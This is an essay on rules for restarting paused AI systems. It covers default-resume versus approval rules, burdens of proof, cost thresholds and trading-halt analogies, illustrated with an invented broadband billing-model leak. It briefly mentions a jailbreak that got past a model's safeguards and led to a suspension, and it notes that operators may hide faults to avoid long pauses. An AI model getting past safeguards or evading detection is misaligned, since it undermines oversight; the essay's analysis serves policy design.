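# Restarting a paused AI system: automatic resumption or affirmative approval

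## Pauses, restart rules and the burden of proof

A pause is a temporary suspension of all or part of an AI system that people are already using. The system's developer, the business that operates it or a public authority can impose one. Under a default-resume rule, the system returns at a set time or after a set event unless someone acts to keep it off. Under a default-off rule, it stays off until a named decision-maker approves its return. Stock exchanges, drug regulators and aviation authorities have long experience with such rules, but AI law has very little. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found none that settles who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

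### Thirty days in an invented case

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI model to answer billing questions. On 1 March a customer asks for her latest invoice, and the model gives her a stranger's, with his name, address and bank details. She reports it, and that afternoon the national data protection authority orders the company to suspend the model. After that, the company reports no repair, the authority issues no further order, and no other customer complains.

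A 30-day limit on the order makes it a default-resume rule. For a month, human staff answer the billing questions and customers wait longer. On 31 March the order lapses and the company switches the model back on, although nobody has decided that it is safe to use. If the fault is still there, the next customer who asks for an invoice may get someone else's.

Under a default-off rule, the order instead runs until the authority approves a restart, so the model stays off after 31 March, possibly for months. That protects customers if the fault remains. But an engineer may have fixed the fault on 3 March by correcting a permission setting in the customer database, without realising that someone had to tell the authority. Customers would then be waiting in a queue because of a fault that no longer exists. One rule risks restarting a faulty model and the other risks keeping a repaired one off,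 so the choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Real companies have had similar trouble. Futurism reported that the accounting software company Sage took its AI assistant offline for several hours after a customer asked for recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts. In May 2026 the communications company Sinch surveyed 2,527 business decision-makers in ten countries. Of the companies that had deployed customer-facing AI agents, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back, and 31% named exposure of customer data as the leading cause (Sinch, *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch*, Stacker, 2026). Sinch sells infrastructure for these systems and has an interest in the result, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

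The engineer's database setting also has a real counterpart. SC Media reported that Sears Home Services, an American repair firm, exposed nearly 3.7 million customer service records through unsecured databases behind its AI support bots. Someone who tested only the bots' answers would probably have missed the exposure.

### Five things to keep apart

A rule-maker has to choose a default, a silence rule, a burden of proof, a standard of proof and a restart authority. Each settles a different matter, but people arguing about restarts tend to conflate them.

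The default covers what happens if nobody does anything. A silence rule is narrower and covers what happens if the decision-maker does not answer a request or report in time. No silence rule applied in the broadband case, because the company never asked for anything. If it had filed a repair report on 5 March and the authority had missed a 20-day deadline to reply, the silence rule would have decided what happened on 25 March.

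The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut a system down after a serious incident. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary missed a five-day deadline, the petition would count as refused, so silence would keep the system off. Perez found the same idea in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which dealt with detonators, small explosive charges that railway staff clipped to the rail as a warning. A driver who set one off had to stop, then go forward cautiously and treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. A legislature could also write the opposite rule, under which an unanswered request counts as approved.

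The party with the burden of proof must produce evidence and persuade, and loses if the evidence falls short. *Black's Law Dictionary*, as quoted in New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, applies this even when the answer is "simply too difficult to find". That could easily happen with AI. Engineers may fail to reproduce a leak and not know whether they have fixed it or just haven't repeated the question that triggered it.

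The two halves of the burden can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it, as vLex's *§ 4.05 Key Points* explains. Under a similar restart rule, the company would have to hand over its logs and test results, since nobody else has them, and the authority would then have to show that the fault remained. The company's half matters because, as Perez points out, the developer usually knows most about a model and also has money and reputation at stake in keeping it running.

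The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. It is separate from the burden of proof, though FindLaw's *Burden Of Proof* notes that people sometimes use "burden of proof" to mean the standard. Two authorities could both require the broadband company to prove its repair but set different standards. A few hundred clean test conversations might be enough for an authority that asks only whether the repair more likely than not worked, but they would not be enough for one that wants near certainty.

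Restart criteria are the stated conditions a paused system must meet before it returns. The restart authority is the person or body that decides whether the system meets them, and need not be whoever ordered the pause. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior stopped deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the order, objecting that the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez describes the dispute as partly about whether the danger justified the stop and partly about who had the authority to make the final decision.

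### How the choices combine

The burden of proof does not necessarily fall on the company under a default-off rule, or on the regulator under a default-resume rule.

EU merger control requires approval but puts the main burden of proof on the regulator. Companies planning a large merger must wait for clearance from the European Commission, but to block the merger the Commission has to show that it would significantly impede competition. In July 2023 the European Court of Justice confirmed that the standard is "more likely than not", rejecting a more demanding test that a lower court had applied, as the lawyers Bavasso, Buckland and Tagliavini report. The burden can also shift by issue. Bavasso and colleagues explain that companies have to demonstrate any efficiencies they claim their merger will bring. A restart rule could likewise require an AI authority to prove that a leak happened and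 the company to prove that it had repaired the cause.

A pause can also be set to expire unless the regulator renews it. Perez proposes emergency stop orders for AI that would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed again that they were still necessary. Each order would state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they have been met. The US Clean Air Act already lets the regulator issue emergency orders for up to sixty days when going to court first is impracticable.

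The table applies four possible rules to the broadband company. "Inconclusive" means the authority has examined the evidence and cannot tell whether the fault remains.

| Rule | Nobody files anything | Company reports a repair, authority never answers | Evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause expires on day 30; authority may renew it if it shows the fault remains | Returns | Returns | Returns |
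| Pause expires on day 30; authority may renew it unless the company shows a repair | Returns | Returns | Stays off |
| Approval required; authority must give it unless it shows the fault remains; silence means refusal | Stays off | Stays off | Returns |
| Approval required; company must show a repair; silence means approval | Stays off | Returns | Stays off |

No two rows have the same set of results. The default determines what happens when nobody acts on a case, while the burden of proof matters when someone examines the case but cannot resolve it. So if an authority has few staff and many paused systems, the default and the silence rule will probably matter more in practice than the legal rules on proof. The burden and standard of proof are likely to matter more for a single prominent system with lawyers on both sides.

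### Kinds of pause

Pauses differ in who orders them. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories sort 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, by what had stopped the system. Nothing had stopped it in 972 of the incidents. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its own product. Agencies and other executive bodies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms and cloud providers imposed 34, and automatic mechanisms inside the systems triggered 32. These figures are a rough guide to where pauses come from, because some of the stops were permanent and the database includes only reported incidents.

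A company that pauses its own system can usually decide when to restart it. The British delivery firm DPD took down its chatbot after an update led it to swear at a customer, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* DPD could choose when to bring it back. By contrast, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021, the driverless-car company needed the permit back to resume those tests.

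What set the pause off also matters, because it affects what anyone would need to prove at the end.

- **A confirmed harm.** Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The danger is plain from the start, and the open question is whether a repair has removed it.
- **A suspected flaw.** Someone has found a weakness, but nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. The suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed the demonstration of a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, and ended after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a separate model that detects and blocks dangerous requests or outputs.
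- **An anomaly alarm.** Monitoring software flags an unusual pattern, which may turn out to be harmless. More monitoring can mean more pauses: in Sinch's survey, companies that called their safeguards fully mature had a rollback rate of 81%, which Sinch attributes to their seeing failures that others miss.
- **A legal breach.** Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can restrict, prohibit or recall a high-risk system if its technical documentation is missing and the provider does not put that right. The model itself may work perfectly well.

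The right restart rule also depends on whether anything needs repair. After a false alarm, nothing does, and a timer may be a reasonable way to end the pause. If a document is missing, someone has to supply it. The broadband company's leak needs a technical repair, which waiting will not provide. At the start of a pause, people often do not know which of these situations they are in, so it is hard to choose the right restart rule in advance.

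A pause can also cover only part of a system. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder measures that a developer can take before a full shutdown: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability, or prohibiting some uses. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts the limit some months later, after adding further restrictions and tracking. The broadband company could have stopped its model from opening account records while still letting it explain how to reset a router.

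How much disruption it causes to keep a system off depends partly on what takes its place. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) recommends planning for this before anything goes wrong, and gives the example of judges going back to their earlier way of working if a sentencing tool proves discriminatory. A default-off rule causes little disruption there. It causes more where the old way of working has gone, or where too few people remain to do it. In Sinch's survey, 35% of organisations named the extra load on human support staff as the main consequence when an agent failed.

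Approval can bring a system back in stages, to limited users or functions first, with a check before each step. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in continuous compliance, begins with a stage in which a person confirms every consequential output before it takes effect. A supervised trial follows, and then an audit of what caused the suspension and whether the repair worked. In the first stage at the broadband company, the model would draft replies and staff would check them before sending. *ARC-2* also points out that operators who expect any suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection, which is a reason to spell out how a system can return. A default-off rule without clear restart criteria could create much the same incentive.

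### Trading halts, clinical holds and recalls

A trading halt temporarily stops trading in one security or a whole market. Halts are a useful comparison for AI pauses because many end automatically, so there is data on what happens next. The comparison is weakest on repair, because traders can use a halt to take in news, whereas thirty days offline does not by itself make a leaking model safer.

A clinical hold is an order by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays or suspends a drug trial. It is a useful comparison because the trial cannot go ahead until the agency agrees. The comparison is weakest on the harm caused by delay, since an experimental drug has few users and a paused AI system may have millions who already depend on it.

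A recall is the correction or removal of a product already sold because of a defect or violation. Like an AI pause, it affects something people already use. The comparison is weakest when it comes to stopping use, because a recalled product may never leave service. The 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, for example, was a software update, as Perez notes, and every car stayed on the road.

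## What decision theory and economics say about the default

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, can quantify the trade-off between restarting a faulty system and keeping a repaired one off. Economics adds that developers and regulators change their behaviour once they know the rule, an effect this calculation leaves out.

### The restart threshold

Let C be the cost of keeping a system off for a week, counting what its users and its owner lose. Let H be the harm it does in a week if it returns with the hazard still present, and let p be the probability that the hazard is still there. Staying off costs C whatever the truth is. Restarting costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p × H. Restarting is therefore the cheaper choice only when

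p × H < C, which is the same as p < C/H.

Suppose several hundred firms rely on an AI assistant, a week without it costs 10 million dollars, and a week of running it with the fault costs 200 million. The threshold for keeping it off is then a 10/200, or 5%, chance that the fault remains. If the engineers think that chance is 20%, restarting has an expected cost of 40 million dollars a week. Keeping the assistant off costs 10 million, so it should stay off.

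The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to H. A system with ten times as many users has roughly ten times the C and ten times the H, so its size alone is no reason for a faster or slower restart. A good fallback lowers the threshold because it reduces C. If human staff can take over most of the work and C drops to 1 million dollars, the threshold drops to 0.5%.

The formula holds only if a faulty system still does its useful work while it does harm, as a leaking billing assistant would. If the fault makes the service worthless, keeping the faulty system off loses nothing, and the threshold becomes C/(C + H), or about 4.8% here. The two thresholds differ much only when H is not far above C.

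In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) reached an equivalent rule by asking how strong evidence should have to be to maximise social welfare. Most of his article deals with penalties for past acts, where the proof requirement works by deterring harmful behaviour but also discourages harmless behaviour. He treats licences, drug approvals and merger clearances separately because those decisions directly determine what happens next. For these, he imagines a tribunal that cannot tell for certain which applicants' acts would harm others. Refusing a harmful applicant gains the harm avoided minus the applicant's lost benefit, while refusing a harmless one loses the benefit. In the notation above, the tribunal should refuse when p × (H − C) is greater than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to p > C/H.

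The civil courts' "more likely than not" standard therefore fits this decision poorly. A 50% standard matches the threshold only if H is exactly twice C. In the example H is twenty times C, so an authority that had to release the assistant unless the fault more likely than not remained would release it at a 49% risk, with an expected cost of 98 million dollars a week. Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should want much more assurance from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from an ordinary driver.

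Kaplow also says that the default doesn't matter in his analysis, because his tribunal always has evidence and always decides. When an AI system is paused, there may be no application and no decision. If no evidence arrives, p stays at its starting value (the prior), which can only be compared with C/H. The right default is therefore the decision a sensible person would make on the prior alone. With a prior of 20% and a threshold of 5%, the system should stay off by default. If the pause came from monitoring software whose alarms are false 98 times in 100, the prior is 2%, which is below the threshold, and the system should resume by default.

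A legislature has to set the default for a whole class of pauses before it knows the facts of any of them. It therefore needs rough estimates of how often such pauses involve a lasting fault and of the ratio of C to H. For AI systems, both estimates are mostly guesswork at present, though the ratio may be easier to guess than C or H alone.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the developer now has a test that catches 90% of persisting hazards and always passes a repaired system. If 1,000 paused systems each have a 20% prior chance of still being faulty, about 200 are faulty. The test fails 180 of those and passes the other 20, along with all 800 repaired systems. About 2.4% of the 820 systems that pass are therefore faulty. That is below the 5% threshold, so a system that passes should restart. A system that fails is certainly faulty and should stay off.

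On the same figures, the best choice without the test is to keep the system off, at a cost of 10 million dollars a week. With the test, the system restarts 82% of the time, at an expected cost of about 4.9 million, and stays off the other 18%. The average cost is then 5.8 million, so the test is worth up to 4.2 million dollars even if the decision stands for only one week.

A weaker test might not change the decision. If it caught only 70% of faults, 60 of the 860 systems that passed would be faulty, or 7%, which is still too many to justify restarting any of them. With these costs and this prior, a test has to catch about 79% of faults before a pass can justify a restart. The catch rate of a real AI test is rarely known, and measuring it can take a very large sample.

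### Waiting for information, and harm that nobody can undo

The threshold is for choosing between restarting and staying off, but there is often a third option of staying off a little longer to find out more. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in 1945, and *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) uses his solution as its benchmark. Wald's decision-maker pays for evidence as it comes in, approves once confidence rises above an upper cut-off, and rejects once it falls below a lower one. Between the two cut-offs, it is better to keep researching than to decide.

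For a paused system, this means that p can be below C/H and a restart can still be premature, if a good test is about to report. How much that matters depends on whether the operator could correct a mistake. Suppose the assistant's future is at stake for ten weeks, the 90% test takes the first week, and nobody repairs a fault that remains. Consider two kinds of fault:

- **A correctable one** shows itself within a week of the restart, after doing 200 million dollars of harm. The operator then switches the system off for the remaining weeks.
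- **A permanent one** does 2 billion dollars of damage at once, for instance by exposing records that nobody can call back.

The table gives expected costs over the ten weeks, in millions of dollars.

| Prior and kind of fault | Restart now | Test for a week, then decide | Stay off throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, correctable | 8.7 | 13.3 | 100 |
| 3%, permanent | 60 | 18.4 | 100 |
| 20%, correctable | 58 | 31.8 | 100 |
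| 20%, permanent | 400 | 66.2 | 100 |

At a 3% prior, the operator should restart at once if the fault would be correctable and test first if it would be permanent. The break-even prior between those two choices is about 5.5% for the correctable fault and 0.6% for the permanent one. Without any test, the threshold for the permanent fault would be 5%, since ten weeks off cost 100 million and the damage would be 2 billion. Irreversible harm therefore raises H and also makes waiting valuable, because a test result can't help once the damage has happened.

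The third row offers an argument for default-resume. If no test exists, restarting at a 20% prior costs 58 million and staying off costs 100 million, even though 20% is far above the simple threshold. Restarting costs less because a week of use is also a test. If a remaining fault would quickly become visible and the operator could stop the system again, the break-even prior without a test rises to about 34%. This is probably the best case for default-resume in pure decision theory, but it depends on someone noticing the fault. The broadband company's customer noticed the leak because a stranger's name was on the invoice, whereas customers had no such sign that the databases behind the Sears bots were open.

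A staged restart provides the same information at a lower cost. If 1% of users get the assistant back first, a week with the fault costs about 2 million dollars instead of 200 million. But a rare fault may take a very long time to show up among so few users.

Switching a system off again also has a cost. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose side effects appear only after they have begun, when they are expensive to undo, and ask when a regulator should promise not to reconsider. Merged companies are hard to separate, and customers who have rebuilt their work around a returning AI system would have to rebuild it again after a second shutdown. If that shutdown cost an extra 50 million dollars, the break-even for restarting at once with a correctable fault would fall from 5.5% to about 4.4%.

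### Who should have to produce the evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to save money. In their model, both sides can obtain the same decisive evidence, both know what it shows, and presenting it costs something. They find that the party with the burden presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party never presents anything. The cheapest arrangement therefore depends on what each side would spend and how often it would have to spend it. The authority should carry the burden only if

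(probability that the fault remains) × (authority's cost of showing it) < (probability that it does not) × (developer's cost of showing that).

Suppose it would cost the authority 2 million dollars to show that the assistant is still faulty, and the developer 200,000 dollars to show that it is repaired. If the probability that it is still faulty is 20%, the expected cost of carrying the burden of proof is 400,000 dollars for the authority and 160,000 for the developer, so the developer should carry it. If the probability is 1%, as after an alarm that is nearly always false, the expected costs are 20,000 and 198,000 dollars, and the burden should move to the authority. Requiring the developer to hand over its files would not necessarily close the gap in costs. Hay and Spier point out that the side receiving them may have to search through large amounts of material without knowing which files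 matter.

The formula covers only the cost of presenting evidence and assumes that the authority can get that evidence. With AI systems, the authority often cannot get it without the developer's help, which strengthens the case for putting the burden on the developer. What an authority can infer from a developer's silence also strengthens that case.

The theory of that inference goes back to two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. If sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, the seller with the best goods will do so, because buyers would otherwise assume the goods are average. Buyers then know that the silent sellers do not have the best goods, which gives the second-best seller a reason to prove quality too. The same reasoning applies to each remaining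 seller in turn, so buyers end up assuming the worst about anyone who stays silent.

In practice, silence is harder to interpret, because a company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that nine out of ten developers could run the 90% test within 30 days and would publish a pass. Of 1,000 paused systems with a 20% prior probability of a fault, 262 will have published nothing by the deadline. Of these, 80 are fine but their developers were unable to test them, and the other 182 still have the fault. Silence therefore raises the probability of a fault from 20% to about 69%. Even with a prior of 3%, which on its own would justify a timer, silence raises the probability to about 22%, well over the threshold.

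This inference works only if a developer gains something by publishing a pass. If the system resumes on day 30 regardless, a developer that has repaired its system has no reason to pay for a test report. The authority then can't tell repaired systems from faulty ones on day 30, because it has learned nothing from the developer, which could have informed it most cheaply. This drawback of a plain default-resume rule is easy to overlook because nobody sees the reports that were never written. A rule-maker could avoid most of it by allowing automatic resumption only if the developer has filed its test results.

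Requiring proof of safety has limits too. A company that rents its model from someone else may be unable to test it properly, so its failure to provide evidence means little. A developer might also run many tests and publish only the one that went well. If it ran ten independent versions of the 90% test on a faulty system, it would have about a 65% chance of passing at least once. An authority that saw only that pass, but knew about the practice, should put the risk at 14% instead of 2.4%. A developer with the burden of proof should therefore have to show every test it ran.

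Testing also costs money, and Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will do too little or too much of it. The developer of a paused AI system may do too little, by skipping a test that would benefit other people more than the developer, or too much, by spending heavily to satisfy an approver who keeps asking for more.

### How much an approver should demand

Henry and Ottaviani's model centres on the danger of the approver who keeps asking. One player, such as a drug company, pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The other, such as a regulator, pays nothing for the research, gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see all the results, and approval is final. The regulator's break-even point is the restart threshold expressed as confidence that the repair worked,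 which is 95% with the figures used above.

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements.

- **One request.** The company may ask for approval once, and the regulator must say yes or no. The company stops its research as soon as the regulator would just barely say yes.
- **Open-ended demands.** The regulator can always ask for more. Since the evidence costs it nothing, it holds out for more than its break-even point. The company expects this and gives up sooner when early results are poor.
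- **A standard fixed in advance.** The regulator announces what it will require and keeps to it. It chooses a more lenient standard than it would insist on under open-ended demands, because a reachable target keeps the company researching.

Both sides do better with a standard fixed in advance than with open-ended demands. For AI, this is a good argument for publishing restart criteria when a pause begins and then sticking to them. In this model, an authority that improvises gets less evidence about the doubtful cases, even if improvising feels more careful.

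Whether a fixed standard or a single request works better depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If research is free and delay is harmless, a fixed standard leads to no mistakes, while a single request lets too many bad products through. As research becomes more expensive or delay more harmful, the order reverses, and society does better when the company has more control. Since a long pause can do great harm to people who already depend on an AI system, this result favours easy restarts. It does not favour automatic resumption after a set time, because even in the arrangement most favourable to the company, nothing goes ahead until the regulator agrees. The model also leaves out lawsuits and damage to reputation, which would give a real developer its own reasons for caution.

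A later model, in *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), drops the assumption that approval is final. Evidence keeps arriving once a product is in use, and a firm or regulator can withdraw it. The ideal policy then has three cut-offs: one for abandoning the tests, a higher one for withdrawing a product already in use, and the highest for introducing it. Between the upper two, a product in use should stay in use, but one still being tested should wait for more evidence. Likewise, at the same p, an AI system could be safe enough to leave running but not safe enough to switch back on, because engineers can test a switched-off system without exposing anybody. The gap may be smaller in practice, because withdrawal is permanent in the model and therefore a more drastic step than a pause.

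Henry and colleagues assume that a firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad. Left alone, it would introduce the product immediately and never withdraw it. They compare making the firm pay for harm, ordering withdrawals, and requiring approval as well. The best combination of these controls depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm.

If those outside benefits are small, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at the socially ideal levels and add liability to keep the firm from wasting effort on unpromising products. If they are large, the regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient than the ideal, because the firm would otherwise give up too early. A billing assistant that mostly benefits the company running it would get the strict treatment, while a free medical advice service might get the lenient one.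 The case for leniency is probably weaker for restarts than for first approvals. Leniency is meant to keep the firm from abandoning its research, and a developer with a profitable system and waiting customers already has good reason to finish the repair.

### Regulators and blame

So far we have assumed that the approver wants what is best for the public, or at least for the people it protects. Real officials also have to think about what happens to them. If they release a system and it leaks again, there are victims, headlines and perhaps a hearing. If they keep a repaired system off for two extra months, the losses may be just as large, but they are spread over many people who may not know whom to blame.

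Henry and Ottaviani's account of the history of American drug law fits this pattern. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 1938 after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people, and again in 1962 after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada. An FDA official could reasonably conclude that people mainly remember harmful approvals.

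The effect on restarts could be large. Suppose the official counts harm in full but feels only a tenth of the losses from delay. The official will then accept at most a 0.5% chance that the system is faulty, while the public would accept 5%. A system that has passed the 90% test has a 2.4% chance of being faulty, so it should be restarted, but the official will refuse. A second, independent pass would lower the risk to about 0.25% and satisfy the official, but the public did not need the extra test or the delay. If no second independent test exists, the system may stay off indefinitely.

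Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator who will later be judged by people who know how things turned out. Such a regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. One explanation uses regret, the gap between what a decision cost and what the best decision would have cost. In the running example, keeping a repaired system off for a week brings a regret of 10 million dollars, and restarting a faulty one brings 190 million. A regulator who cannot put a probability on the fault and wants to keep the worst possible regret small will prefer keeping the system off to restarting it for all users. If a partial restart is possible, this regulator will allow it for 5% of users, which makes the regret 9.5 million dollars whether or not the system is faulty.

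Malladi's argument is theoretical, with no estimate of the size of the effect. But it implies that a default-off rule is likely to be stricter in practice than on paper. Anyone who sets the rule by calculating C/H and then gives it to an official with a threshold of 0.5% will get more delay than they planned for.

The usual response is to set a deadline for the official's answer, as the FDA has for clinical holds. A deadline alone may not help, since an official who fears blame can refuse on the last day. It works better if the official has to give reasons based on criteria published in advance, because refusing then also carries some risk of embarrassment. A rule that treats silence as approval goes further by making inaction dangerous for the official, but it also lets faulty systems restart whenever the authority is merely short of staff. With a 20% prior, that would be a poor tradeoff,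 though it might be acceptable once the developer has filed a passing test result.

Automatic resumption does not remove the blame for a restart either. An official who would be nervous about approving a restart may be just as nervous about letting a timer run out, and may renew the pause every time, though each renewal requires someone to act.

### Why a hard restart can mean fewer pauses

Many pauses are a developer's own choice, and a developer making that choice will consider how hard it would be to restart the system. This is what Kaplow calls a mixed case, where the prospect of being refused approval changes what people do beforehand.

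Suppose a developer gets a warning that its system may have a serious fault. If the warning is right and the system keeps running, the harm will total 200 million dollars over the whole episode (H above was a weekly figure). Pausing prevents the harm and costs 10 million dollars a week, as before. A developer that expects a two-week pause will expect it to cost 20 million, so it will pause if the chance of harm is above 20/200, or 10%. If it expects the pause to last ten weeks, the cost rises to 100 million, and it will pause only if the chance is above 50%.

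When the chance of harm is between 10% and 50%, then, a suspect system keeps running because of the strict restart rule, which was meant to stop faulty systems from coming back. At a 30% chance, the expected damage is 60 million dollars, and a two-week pause costing 20 million would have prevented it.

This is the favourable case, because the developer bears all of the harm. If half of it falls on other people and the developer never has to compensate them, the developer weighs the cost of pausing against 100 million dollars of harm instead of 200 million. It will pause for two weeks only if the chance of harm is above 20%, and for ten weeks only if the harm is certain. *ARC-2* warned that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent will try to avoid detection, and the arithmetic suggests that long but temporary suspensions can have a similar effect.

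There are several possible replies, and they are not equally good.

If the authority has to decide within two weeks, the developer's threshold returns to 10%, provided the developer believes the authority will meet the deadline and will not simply refuse. A staged restart can also lower the threshold, though by less. If the system regains 80% of its value after two weeks and the rest after ten, the pause costs 36 million dollars and the threshold is 18%.

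Another option is to punish developers that ignore a warning. This can work, but only if the penalty is very large. A developer that expects its system to be off for ten weeks would have to face an extra $800 million penalty whenever the harm occurred, four times the harm, to bring its threshold back down to 10%. It would also have to believe that investigators would find the warning in its files, and a large penalty gives it another reason not to write such warnings down.

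Lighter restart terms for voluntary pauses look more promising. A developer that stops its own system before anyone is hurt could keep the right to restart it after filing its test results, while a system that an authority had to shut down would need approval. The developer would then benefit from acting early, and the authority would still get the test results. A developer could abuse this rule by pausing voluntarily just before a shutdown order arrives. A rule-maker could limit the lighter terms to pauses that begin before the authority has opened a case. But a developer will often know about a fault well before the authority does, and may use that time to decide which terms it would prefer.

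## Trading halts: market data on automatic resumption

American stock exchanges have automatically paused trading in individual stocks since 2010, and trading normally resumes without anyone's approval. The exchanges record when each pause began, so researchers can measure what happened before and after it.

### How trading in one stock stops and restarts

The exchanges introduced these pauses after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed within minutes. The current rules are in the Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which the exchanges run jointly under the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the plan's text. Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes.

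1. The exchanges' data service sets a price band of 5% either side of that average, from $23.75 to $26.25. No exchange may carry out an ordinary trade outside the band. Smaller companies get 10%, and very cheap shares get more.
2. If the lowest price that any seller is asking drops to $23.75, a 15-second clock starts. Trading carries on if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or if the sellers withdraw them.
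3. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock must declare a five-minute pause. Nobody can trade, but traders can still enter and cancel orders.
4. After five minutes, the exchange tries to reopen with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. That price has to fall within limits known as collars.
5. If the orders would balance only at a price outside the collars, the exchange extends the pause, usually by another five minutes, and tries again.

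The pause ends when the exchange reports a reopening price. The LULD Plan's website still describes an older rule, under which all markets could resume after a second five minutes even if the auction had failed. The exchanges have since added a condition to the timer, but software checks that condition and no official has to approve the resumption.

Another provision is close to a silence rule. If a technical fault stops the listing exchange from reopening the stock, the exchange has to report this. Other exchanges may then resume trading, but only once at least ten minutes have passed since the pause began and new price bands are in place.

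### Stopping the whole market

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading everywhere for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from its previous close before 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall closes the market for the day, according to the SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that the breakers are for declines so severe that the market may run out of willing buyers. They began as a pilot, which the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made permanent.

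The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, according to an SEC release on the pilot. After a 7% halt, the market's decline can reach 13% before trading stops again. A market that keeps falling therefore has two short halts that end automatically, followed by a long one.

The exchanges recently had to write rules for hours when a reopening auction might not work. Overnight trading on the major exchanges starts on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The overnight rules, finalized in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), include price bands of about 20% but no automatic pauses. An exchange can still halt a stock, but the stock then stays halted until the protected hours end at 4 a.m.

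The exchanges' reasoning is useful for AI. They expected too few overnight traders for an efficient auction and did not know enough to design another way of reopening. They therefore kept automatic resumption but postponed it until more people would be trading. They plan to propose permanent rules in 2027, once they have data. The data may accumulate slowly, since they estimated from an existing overnight platform that only about one security a day would reach the bands.

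### A suspension that expires with a duty behind it

The SEC can also suspend trading in a stock, for instance when it doubts a company's public statements about its finances. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act allows a suspension of up to ten business days. What happens after the suspension depends on where the stock trades.

If an exchange lists the stock, trading resumes when the order expires. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on trading suspensions says that quoting, the public posting of prices at which brokers will buy and sell, does not resume automatically for shares that trade over the counter, through brokers instead of an exchange. A broker must first review specified information about the company under the SEC's Rule 15c2-11 and Rule 6432 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokers' own regulator. Investors may still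 be able to trade if they approach a broker unprompted, but the bulletin warns that this can be very risky without current and reliable information.

When a ten-day SEC trading suspension ends, the burden of proof falls on a broker rather than on the SEC or the company, and the broker may have little to gain from taking it on. According to Securities Lawyer 101, a law-firm blog, few brokers will accept the liability of filing the necessary form for a suspended company, and few suspended companies return to normal trading. The blog gives no figures, and some of those companies probably should not return. Still, the arrangement shows how a ten-day pause can become indefinite when the only people who can end it would rather not. The same could happen to an AI system if the law required an outside auditor to sign off on a restart and made the auditor liable for whatever the system did next.

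| Type of stop | How long it lasts | What brings trading back |
|---|---|---|
| One stock, during the day | Five minutes, with extensions | An auction finds a price within the collars |
| Whole market, after a 7% or 13% fall | 15 minutes | The time runs out |
| Whole market, after a 20% fall | The rest of the day | The next trading day |
| One stock, overnight | The rest of the protected hours | The protected hours end |
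| SEC suspension, exchange-listed stock | Up to ten business days | The order expires |
| SEC suspension, over-the-counter stock | Up to ten business days, then indefinitely | A broker completes the review |

### What happens after trading resumes

One purpose of a trading halt is to calm the market. The usual measure of calm is volatility, the size of the swings in a share's price. The main studies find that volatility is higher after a halt.

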